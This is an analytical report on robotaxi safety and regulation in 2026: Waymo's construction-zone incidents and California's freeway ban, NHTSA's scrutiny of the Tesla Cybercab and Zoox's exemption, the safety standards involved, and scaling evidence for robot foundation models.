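| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight new incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
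| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall without a finished remedy |

The events up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn counts come from AutoSpies. The return to freeways seems to have been gradual, since on 29 July Holt (2026) still described it as starting in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May. He recalls construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up and he thought they were going to die.

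A detailed map usually helps a driverless car because it shows the lanes before the sensors can see them. But when construction closes a ramp, a map that hasn't been updated still shows it as open, and the software has to give more weight to the sign or cones marking the closure. Waymo could in principle have added the planned Phoenix closures to its maps beforehand. After April it improved the cars' information about closures and their response to them, but a month later seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area.

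Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two errors could combine. Suppose the software puts the chance that a lane is closed at 30% and sets the penalty for driving in a closed lane at 100. The expected penalty for moving into that lane is then 30. If the penalty for staying in its current lane beside a swerving truck is 40, the car moves into the closed lane. It would stay out if the software put the chance of a closure at 90%, or if the penalty for driving in a closed lane were 300, because either change raises the expected penalty to 90.

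Waymo's June update addressed both errors. It improved how cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. These changes also carry risks, because a planner that puts a very high penalty on cones might brake hard on an open freeway for one that has fallen off a lorry.

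### Testing whether the remedy worked

The 13 incursions in spring fell on only three days in about six months of public freeway service. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so counting days is better than counting cars. Incursions occurred on about one day every two months, so early in the autumn Waymo could easily have believed that the June update had solved the problem even if it had not.

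If such days come at random and the update had changed nothing, the chance of getting through three months without one would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. A clean record from late June to the end of September would have been only weak evidence that the update worked. Waymo would have needed about six months without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. More freeway driving would shorten that period, but Waymo has not published how much of its mileage is on freeways.

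The number of road closures a car encounters would be a better measure of how thoroughly a fix has been tested than months or miles driven. If the old software wrongly entered one closure in 1,000, the updated software must handle about 3,000 without an error before anyone can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Waymo can collect closures faster by seeking out roadworks with a specialist at the wheel, or by varying recorded closures in simulation. It would still have to test the software on closures that its engineers did not use to develop the fix, and the new version could still fail at a closure unlike any of these.

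According to The Straits Times, Waymo says the latest incidents occurred in "unusual circumstances", but eleven incidents in less than six weeks suggest that such circumstances are not very unusual for a fleet of this size.

### California's order

On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

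No map can show a traffic break in advance, so the car has to infer what the officers want. The second November recall concerns a similar weakness. On 8 May, an officer directing traffic by hand stopped a Waymo at an intersection. Passing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it moved off and collided with another vehicle. Like Uber's software in 2018, the car apparently stopped using information from a moment earlier that it still needed.

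The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the restriction six days later. According to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the agency called the company's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The agency also noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents.

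In 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. The rules of April 2026 expressly allow it to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions instead. The order against Waymo is a limit of this kind, since it bars the company's cars from freeways but not from ordinary streets. The rules also require a company applying for a permit to disclose conditions in which its cars cannot operate reliably, such as construction zones, according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The company must also certify that it has a process for keeping its maps consistent with changes to the road.

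Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it announced the new recalls on 20 November. There was no sign of a return to California's freeways by the end of the month.

### No injuries, but an "imminent hazard"

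Waymo emphasises that the construction-zone incidents in November caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but there were too few incidents to rule out quite a high risk. If each incursion had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 5% chance that all 11 in the autumn were harmless. If the 13 in spring were harmless too, the corresponding risk per incursion is about 12%. The evidence is weaker still because cars that enter the same closure on the same night face similar conditions.

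Even a much smaller risk would be serious. If incursions continued at the autumn rate and each had a 2% chance of causing an injury, there would be about one injury every six months. Construction workers may be on foot a few metres from cars moving at freeway speed.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its low overall crash rate does not address the DMV's concern. The DMV can also act before anyone is injured, because it may revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech explains.

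The ban makes Waymo less appealing for airport trips, which are a large part of the business it hopes to win. Philip Koopman points out that reaching San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets is "not a lot of fun". Some passengers will go back to human drivers, and others will ride in Waymos on ordinary streets, where fatal crashes are more common than on freeways, at least when humans drive.

Even so, Koopman welcomes the state's stricter approach, and the case for it is strong. Waymo changed its procedures after April and its software after May, but its cars entered closed lanes again after each change. The people most at risk were workers who had not chosen to take part. If the DMV had relied on the fleet's good average safety record, those workers would have borne the risk of a third attempt at a fix.

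The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its corrections work, including around emergency vehicles. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures or miles that would take. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but a specialist who takes over early may prevent an error and so hide whether the software has improved. Engineers then have to simulate what the car would have done, and the DMV has to decide how far to trust the simulation.

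## Cybercab and Zoox: approving vehicles without a steering wheel

Waymo's taxis are modified production cars, so they have a steering wheel and pedals, which nobody uses during a ride. Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox's robotaxi have neither, and US vehicle rules were written for cars that need them. Tesla itself certified the Cybercab and began paid rides in Austin on 3 September 2026. Zoox also certified its own vehicle in 2022, but after a long dispute with NHTSA it applied for an exemption, which took effect on 31 July 2026.

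### How a manufacturer certifies its own car

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet every applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard, and no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates if a car appears not to meet the standards. The law forbids a manufacturer to issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect.

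Several of these standards require equipment that only a driver would use. The table draws on NHTSA's exemption notice (2026) and two articles, Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* and Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026).

| Standard | Equipment that assumes a driver | Zoox exempt from part of it | NHTSA has questioned Tesla about it |
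|---|---|---|---|
| 101, 102, 126 | Controls, gear display, stability-control warning light | No | Yes |
| 103, 104, 205 | Defrosting, wipers, clear windscreen glass | Yes | Not reported |
| 108 | Lamps, including indicators that cancel as the steering wheel turns back | Yes | Yes |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Yes | Yes |
| 135 | Brake pedal | Yes | Yes |
| 201, 208 | Sun visors, position of airbag warning labels | Yes | Not reported |

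### The Cybercab audit

NHTSA opened its audit on the day the Austin service began. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A week later the agency issued a legal demand for sworn answers to 21 requests (Lambert, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, 2026).

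The maximum penalty of $139 million is for failing to answer the requests fully and truthfully, not for putting the car on the road. Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* gives the rate as $27,874 per violation per day. If each unanswered request counted as a separate violation, the penalty for ignoring all 21 would reach the maximum after nearly eight months.

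Tesla has not publicly explained its reasoning. Lambert expects it to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. This argument is stronger for some standards than for others. A rule about what the driver must be able to see in a mirror arguably does not apply when there is no driver. But standard 135 requires the service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control", a requirement that does not depend on who is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, says in Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* that he sees no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab complies.

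Tesla might instead have certified the cars with a steering wheel and pedals attached and then removed these controls. NHTSA asked about this too, because US law prohibits manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. Tesla's guide for emergency services mentions Cybercabs with manual controls, but describes them as test vehicles.

Zoox's experience counts against Tesla. When Zoox certified its robotaxi in June 2022, it also claimed full compliance, but NHTSA's inspection found several violations, according to InsideEVs. In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors compulsory even in a driverless vehicle. In August 2025, NHTSA let Zoox use its vehicles for demonstrations and closed the investigation, but Zoox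 had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied. If NHTSA accepted Tesla's claim, it would have to explain why it treated Zoox differently. But the Zoox dispute took three years to resolve, so Tesla may expect to carry many passengers before it gets a ruling.

NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline from 30 September to 30 October. Tesla answered in time but asked the agency to treat the whole response as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The only substantial public document was the 30-page guide for emergency services, which does not explain how the car meets the rules on brakes or mirrors. Tesla may have good commercial reasons to protect test data and designs, but it is harder to see why its list of the standards it considers inapplicable should be a trade secret.

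NHTSA had not ruled that the Cybercab violates any standard when Tesla's response became public. Wallstreet-online's *Tesla lässt ausgewählte Käufer Robotaxis vorbestellen* reports that Tesla began taking orders from selected private buyers in mid-November, with delivery in December. If NHTSA rules against the car, Tesla would normally have to recall it, unless the agency accepts that the violation does not matter for safety. Waymo could carry out its recalls by changing software or restricting routes, but adding a brake pedal to the Cybercab would require a hardware change.

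### The exemption and its limits

A manufacturer that can't comply with the standards may ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It has to meet one of four legal grounds and show that the exemption is in the public interest. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox applied on the ground that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025. NHTSA invited public comments the following March and made its decision at the end of July 2026, more than 11 months after the application. General Motors had sought an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle that Cruise planned to use, but never received one.

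Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Its fleet numbered 105 when it recalled every vehicle for failing to detect heavy smoke, so the cap leaves it plenty of room to grow. But Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) says that Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions. At 2,500 a year, the first million would take 400 years.

The exemption also gives NHTSA some control over how the vehicles operate. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the main conditions. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not run in adverse weather. Zoox must disclose major software releases, report monthly on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent danger. The Straits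 Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* adds that Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public. Zoox also needs state permits before it can charge for rides in California. It planned to start in Las Vegas in August.

Tesla accepted none of these federal conditions when it certified the Cybercab itself. Zoox, which admitted that its vehicle broke the rules, therefore faces closer supervision of its driving than Tesla, which says its vehicle complies. This gives the next manufacturer a poor incentive, unless NHTSA enforces the existing standards against Tesla.

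The agency is also rewriting those standards and has started work on eight changes, including to the rules on pedals, wipers, lights and mirrors. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. It hopes to finish the changes within months, but Primary Ignition considers the brake rule unlikely to take effect before 2028. New rules would remove much of the dispute over future Cybercabs, but each car has to meet the standards in force when it is built. An interim rule of July 2026 lets NHTSA grant exemptions to existing vehicles, which gives Tesla a possible fallback, though the cap on numbers would remain.

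### Why a compliant car can still drive badly

Federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, glass and airbags, but they include no driving test because states test and license human drivers. In a driverless car, the manufacturer also supplies the driver, and no federal standard yet sets out how well it must drive. Adding a working brake pedal to a Cybercab would bring it closer to meeting the standards without changing how it drives. Waymo's cars have the usual controls and have still driven into closed freeway lanes.

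NHTSA's decision on Zoox has the same limitation. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's equipment performs better than the standards require, but added that "we still want to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". He expects the first federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. Until then, developers rely mostly on voluntary engineering standards.

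### Four engineering standards

Different standards deal with different reasons why a driverless car could drive into a lane closed by a row of cones.

**ISO 26262** covers faults, such as a camera that fails or a computer that freezes. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily a driver or another person could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. A life-threatening hazard in an everyday situation gets level B if almost any driver could control it, and D if few could. Removing the driver can therefore raise the same component from B to D.

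The standard also calls for engineers to trace each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it. A neural network has no separate code for recognising cones, because millions or billions of weights jointly affect everything it recognises. A network that misses a row of cones also has no fault in the usual sense, since the processor has correctly performed the calculation the weights define.

**ISO 21448** covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. Developers look for conditions that expose a weakness in the design, such as low sun behind the cones, and test whether the result is dangerous. They classify driving situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and try to shrink both hazardous groups. The unknown hazards are the difficult ones because developers can't count situations they haven't thought of. Learned software makes them harder to find. Engineers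 can often work out where a hand-written rule will fail, but a network may respond differently to two images that look the same to a person. Retraining it to handle one situation can also worsen its response to another it used to handle correctly.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI. It requires developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its operating conditions, analyse its errors and monitor it after release. To cover closed lanes, for example, the data should include cones at night, in rain and lying on their side. But the document cannot specify how many examples are enough. Developers must also choose which categories to cover, and a dataset with every listed combination of weather and light might still lack a lorry carrying a stack of cones.

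UL 4600 requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole product, including maintenance, remote staff and updates. It lists topics the developer must address but doesn't prescribe a design or a passing score. The developer must also choose what to measure once the cars are on the road, so that wrong claims in the safety case can be detected. A new version of learned software can behave differently in almost any situation, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply. An assessor can check that the argument is complete and supported by evidence, but a thorough safety case doesn't guarantee that the car is safe.

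### A safety case for closed lanes

No finite amount of testing can show that a car never enters closed lanes, so the developer first needs to claim a maximum rate, such as one in every 10,000 closures the car encounters. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows most closures before the car arrives | Comparison with road agencies' records and with closures the fleet finds | Agencies do not plan crashes or police stops |
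| The car recognises closures that are missing from the map | Tests on real, staged and simulated closures | The tests may contain too few unusual closures |
| The planner keeps out of every closure the car knows about | Simulations with competing hazards, such as a swerving truck | Engineers choose which hazards to include |
| New software does at least as well as the old | The same tests before every release, plus new ones | Developers may tune the software to familiar tests |

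Suppose the map shows 90% of closures, the car in tests fails to recognise one closure in 1,000 using only its sensors, and, for simplicity, the planner never makes a mistake. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car enters 0.1 × 0.001 of all closures, or one in 10,000, and the claim holds.

The weakest assumption is that the map and the sensors fail independently. Road agencies plan most roadworks in advance and mark them neatly, so these closures are likely to be on the map and easy to recognise. The closures missing from the map include the sudden, untidy ones. If all the failures in the tests came from the unmapped tenth, the car misses one in 100 of those and enters one closure in 1,000 overall, ten times as many as the developer claimed, even though both of the developer's measurements were correct. In this example the map adds nothing, because it only warns the car about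 closures that the sensors would have recognised anyway.

The developer therefore needs to test unmapped closures separately. As with Waymo's freeway update, showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 unmapped closures without a miss, and a fleet would have to pass about 30,000 closures of all kinds to encounter that many. Simulated and staged closures can reduce the number of real ones needed, but the safety case then needs another sub-claim, that they are as hard to recognise as real closures. The planner also needs its own tests, since wrong priorities may have contributed to Waymo's incidents in May.

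Waymo applies the same kind of reasoning to its whole service. The approach it published in 2023 groups hazards into three layers: the design of the vehicle and its computers, how the car drives, and the day-to-day operation of the fleet. For each layer, Waymo argues that the remaining risk is acceptable and assesses how credible the supporting evidence is. It treats the safety case as open to revision as it gathers evidence on the road. The release criteria it published in 2025 are more concrete and include predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and the fleet's record in service.

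These publications are more informative than anything Tesla has released about how it approved the Cybercab. But Waymo has published its method rather than its complete safety case. Outsiders cannot see how many closures it tested before it opened freeway rides to the public, or what it assumed about closures missing from its maps, and a regulator would need those details to check the reasoning above.

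A draft House bill of May 2026 would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles, with evidence that each is at least as safe as a comparable human-driven vehicle. Baker Donelson says efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

### Approval before sale

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a car. An authority or its technical service checks the design and tests samples, and the approval then covers every car of that type. Under EU rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management and examine its safety evidence. An EU authority would therefore have considered the Cybercab's missing pedal before the car carried paying passengers.

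Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* reports that the EU also limits driverless vehicles to 1,500 per model per year, and that Tesla plans to build one million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. Under the present limit, Tesla could register at most 0.15% of that output in the EU.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before a car may drive itself, on top of ordinary vehicle approval. The safety principles that guide authorisation must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the American bill's, which does not require the human driver in the comparison to be careful. A company must also take legal responsibility for how the car drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services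 before then.

China also approves vehicles before sale, and it has introduced automation in small steps. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models for use on certain roads, at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and 50 km/h in Chongqing. Local governments separately license robotaxi trials and services.

Approval before sale makes a company argue that its vehicle is safe before it exposes the public to the risk, and lets the authority attach conditions. It is unlikely to reveal rare errors, because an authority may watch a car for only days or weeks, and the software will change after approval. Approval systems therefore need reports from the road as much as the American system does, and the conditions on Zoox's exemption already combine the two approaches.

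Most international rules on automated driving are still narrow. UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan use, covers Level 3 lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation and sent it to the world forum for vehicle regulations for a vote in June. The draft covers automated driving systems in general and would require a safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after adoption, so no manufacturer could use this one to get a car approved in 2026. A parallel text is meant for countries outside the UN's type-approval agreement, including the United States and China. A country that votes for such a text must start the process of bringing it into national law but need not complete it.

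## Robot foundation models: what more data and larger models have bought

Companies that build general-purpose robots want one learned policy that can load a washing machine, pack a box and put shoes on a rack, in rooms it never encountered in training. This is a broader task than that of a driverless taxi, which does one job on roads that the authority approving it can at least list. The companies train a robot foundation model on data from many tasks or robots, then adapt it to particular jobs. They expect such models to improve with scale, as language models have, and in 2026 several teams measured how much they improve.

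### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. A VLA usually has two parts. The larger is a vision-language model already trained on pictures and text, much of it from the web, so it can recognise a shoe before it is trained on any robot data. The smaller, the action generator, learns from demonstrations how to turn the vision-language model's output and the robot's current joint positions into movements.

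Google's RT-1 (2022) learned from a large set of robot demonstrations, and RT-2 (2023) added web data. The web data helped RT-2 follow unfamiliar instructions, but robot data still limited its physical skills, as Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Precision*.

RT-2 produced movements in the same way that a language model produces words. Many newer VLAs generate them as continuous numbers, often by a method called flow matching, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, describe. During training, the developer mixes a demonstrated movement A with random noise ε:

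A_τ = (1 − τ)·ε + τ·A

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network receives the mixture and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few steps in the directions it predicts. Suppose the correct movement is 4 cm to the left, counted as +4, and the random starting value is 2 cm to the right, or −2. The network should output 6, and four steps, each a quarter of that, lead from −2 to −0.5, 1, 2.5 and finally 4.

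The random start helps the network avoid averaging different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts a single best movement tends to average the two and hit the cup. With flow matching, one random start leads to the left and another to the right.

The network outputs a "chunk" of perhaps 16 or 30 commands at a time, which the robot carries out while the network computes the next chunk. The arm therefore moves smoothly even if each run of the network takes a third of a second.

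But the robot then acts on old information. Suppose it carries out 20 commands a second and uses 16 from each chunk, so a chunk lasts 0.8 seconds. If the model takes 0.4 seconds to produce the next chunk, and someone reaches in just after the camera has taken its picture, the policy may not respond for 1.2 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre a second covers 60 cm in that time, so a separate, faster safety system has to be able to stop it.

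### What more robot data does

The web holds billions of pictures of objects but very few records of the motor commands a robot would need to pick them up. Developers often collect this data by teleoperation: a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records images and its movements. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of such data from nine types of two-armed robot. One operator working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to produce that much.

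*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes a robot control policy trained mostly on data collected without robots. People recorded more than 100,000 hours of movement while doing tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices with hand-held grippers fitted with cameras. A separate AI model labelled all of it in about two weeks by describing how the scene changed in each short segment. The team then trained the policy on about 10,000 further hours, mostly from real robots, so that it could control robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

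Xiaomi's scaling experiments used only about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours because computing power was limited. The team tested real robots on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms and with objects that were absent from training. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without any of the hand-held data, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. Model size also mattered. With all 20,000 hours, the smallest model succeeded 61% of the time, and one about four times as large succeeded 79% of the time.

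These are large gains, and the curve had not flattened. But each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by only about a fifth, from 47% to 25% over three doublings. At that pace, reaching 1% would take about 15 more doublings, or about 650 million hours of data. Four tasks are too few for a serious forecast, but collecting more of the same data looks like a very expensive way to make a robot reliable. Developers can also improve a policy in other ways, such as reinforcement learning on the robot itself.

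Wu and colleagues also found that success kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, on 25 tasks and three types of real robot. In a wider test, they adapted LingBot-VLA to 100 tasks on four types of robot, using 130 demonstrations for each task. The robots succeeded in 17% of attempts, with three minutes allowed for each. In simulation, on a different set of 50 tasks, the same model succeeded 87–89% of the time. A buyer can therefore infer little from a high score in simulation about what the robot will do on a real table.

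Physical Intelligence, an American company, presented its model π0.5 in 2025 as able to generalise to the open world. Competitors who tested it got weaker results. On the 100 tasks it succeeded 13% of the time. When Xiaomi adapted it to four new tasks, using an average of less than ten hours of data per task, it succeeded in 40% of attempts, against 75% for Xiaomi's own model. Both competitors stood to gain if π0.5 did badly, though both adapted it on the same data as their own models. These results don't show how the companies rank now, because Physical Intelligence has since described a newer model, π0.7, and neither comparison includes Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models.

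There is less evidence on long unattended runs. Xiaomi filmed a robot packing a suitcase by itself for more than ten minutes, a long run for such a policy but a small part of a working day. If a robot did 48 ten-minute jobs in an eight-hour shift and succeeded at 79%, someone would have to step in about ten times.

### What a larger model does

Developers want to know how much a larger model will help before they pay for it. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tried to find a formula for this in *RoboJEPA*. Their system is a world model rather than a VLA, which means it predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes a given movement. To act, it predicts the results of many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

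The team trained versions with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters (mostly weights) on public data from 12 robot platforms, including 6,692 hours of recorded movements. They then fitted the prediction error L to the amount of computing C used in training:

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ·ln C) + E

E is the error that would remain however much computing the developer used. If γ were zero, each tenfold increase in computing would multiply the rest of the error by the same factor. A non-zero γ lets that factor change as computing grows. The formula held well beyond the scale at which the team had fitted it. Models with lower errors also did better at planning. In simulated kitchens, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that required handling objects. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding.

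Yu and colleagues tested much larger models. They attached the same kind of untrained action generator to six vision-language models, with 2 to 552 billion parameters, and trained each version equally on the same robot data. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, every version succeeded more than 90% of the time. They then tested the versions, without retraining, on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings. The largest version succeeded 45.1% of the time and the best of the others 31.3%.

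Size may not explain the whole difference. Among the smaller models, larger ones were not reliably better. In one family, the version with 2 billion parameters scored 29.3% and the version with 32 billion scored 22.8%. The 552-billion model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also comes from another developer, has a different design and received more than twice as much input for each observation. Because only one model of that size was tested, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of these other differences.

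The same caution applies to the claim that a larger model needs fewer demonstrations. With only five demonstrations per task, the largest policy beat a 2-billion-parameter one by 38 percentage points after 5,000 training steps, but by 10 points after 20,000. Much of the larger model's advantage was that it learned faster, which is useful but matters less if a developer can train for longer.

The largest model took a median of 216 ms to produce a chunk, compared with 115 ms for a 2-billion-parameter model. That is fast for its size, because the model activates only some of its parameters for each piece of input and the policy uses only the first half of the model. But it ran on four H200 data-centre processors. At 4 bits each, half of its 552 billion weights would fill about 138 GB, more than four times the memory of Tesla's AI4 computer. A robot would therefore need either a connection to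 a server and a safe way to stop if the connection failed, or a smaller model distilled from the large one.

Yu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot, which had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in.

| Policy | Charger near its usual place | Charger or socket moved |
|---|---|---|
| 2-billion backbone | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| π0.5 backbone | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
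| 552-billion backbone | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 |

The difference between 9 and 4 successes suggests that one policy is better, but two equally good policies with 13 successes between them would differ by five or more about 6% of the time. The difference between 9 and 8 is not evidence that either policy is better. The π0.5 backbone is far smaller than the largest model but had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, so that data may have provided most of the benefit that the extra 550 billion parameters did. Even the best policy took nearly two minutes to do a job that takes a person a few seconds.

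Results in the paper's appendix suggest that a policy's error on recorded demonstrations is not a reliable way to judge it without running the robot. On demonstrations kept aside for checking, the smallest and largest policies predicted the human's movements almost equally well, with average errors of 0.0095 and 0.0094, but on the robot one succeeded more than twice as often as the other. Xu and colleagues also found that this kind of error did not reliably track success. The error of the RoboJEPA world model seems to be a better guide, but it measures how well the model predicts what will happen to the scene, not how well it predicts the human's movements.

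### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Yu and colleagues were partly inspired by experiments in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, controlled robots. Several of the researchers work at Galbot, a robotics company that ran one of the main studies. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team gave Astra camera images and the robot's position and let it choose where the gripper should go next. Conventional control software then moved the joints.

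On ten simulated tasks that mostly involved picking things up and putting them in the right place, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, while π0.5, without adaptation to these tasks, succeeded in 18. On ten harder two-arm tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts by itself and in 48% when it reviewed and corrected movements that π0.5 proposed. In that setup, 86% of the movements still came from π0.5.

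*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra came first on the full RoboDojo simulation benchmark, ahead of 40 policies built for robots. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had succeeded less than 1% of the time. The table compares Astra's success rates with those Xiaomi Robotics reports for its own model on the same benchmark.

| What the tasks test | GPT-6 Astra | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
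| New objects and layouts | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 3.6% |
| Remembering earlier events | 38.7% | 6.6% |
| Many steps in a row | 8.3% | 23.7% |
| Precise movement | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 13.9% |

Astra is much better at working out what to do, and Xiaomi's model is much better at doing it accurately. (Xiaomi's model received no record of past images, which partly explains its low score for memory.)

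Astra is also far too slow to control most robots directly. In one of the Galbot Team's tests, 30 seconds of simulated walking took nearly three hours because it required 250 calls to the model, each lasting about 40 seconds. The simulator paused during each call, but a real robot would have fallen over. None of the five attempts reached the goal.

Other teams reach similar conclusions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) calls the model a clear leap but lists time, cost, safety and recovery from failures among the remaining problems. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) warns that each early report covers only particular benchmarks or settings.

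### Why precision is harder to buy

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this pattern. They trained policies in simulation to put a peg into a hole, stack thin blocks and roll a ball to a target, and varied how much error each task allowed. For the peg, they varied the clearance P, the gap between the peg and the hole, from 10 mm down to 4 mm. They then estimated the number of demonstrations N that a policy would need to reach a given success rate:

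log N = m/(P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the task and the success rate. The important constant is c, the smallest clearance that the system could ever manage. As P approaches c, the fraction and the number of demonstrations needed both grow without limit. The table uses the fitted constants for the peg, for which c was 2.35 mm. It assumes base-2 logarithms because the constants then agree with the paper's other results.

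| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 310,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

The largest numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data, since the team trained each policy on at most a few thousand demonstrations. The formula is also tentative, because the team tested only five clearances for the peg, trained one policy for each combination of clearance and data size, and chose the value of c that best fit the points. Almost any smooth curve would seem to fit well under those conditions. But the practical finding does not depend on the exact formula. A small tightening of the tolerance can reduce performance by more than a huge increase in data can make up for.

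More data helps in unfamiliar rooms because a robot trained on a thousand kitchens has probably encountered a drawer handle like the one in front of it. Web images can fill some of the gaps. Precision, by contrast, depends on whether the robot can distinguish a peg that is lined up from one that is slightly off. The policies used images 256 pixels wide. If a fixed camera covers a scene 60 cm wide, each pixel covers 2.3 mm. A network can estimate positions somewhat more finely than that, but another thousand demonstrations recorded with the same camera add little information about the last millimetre of alignment.

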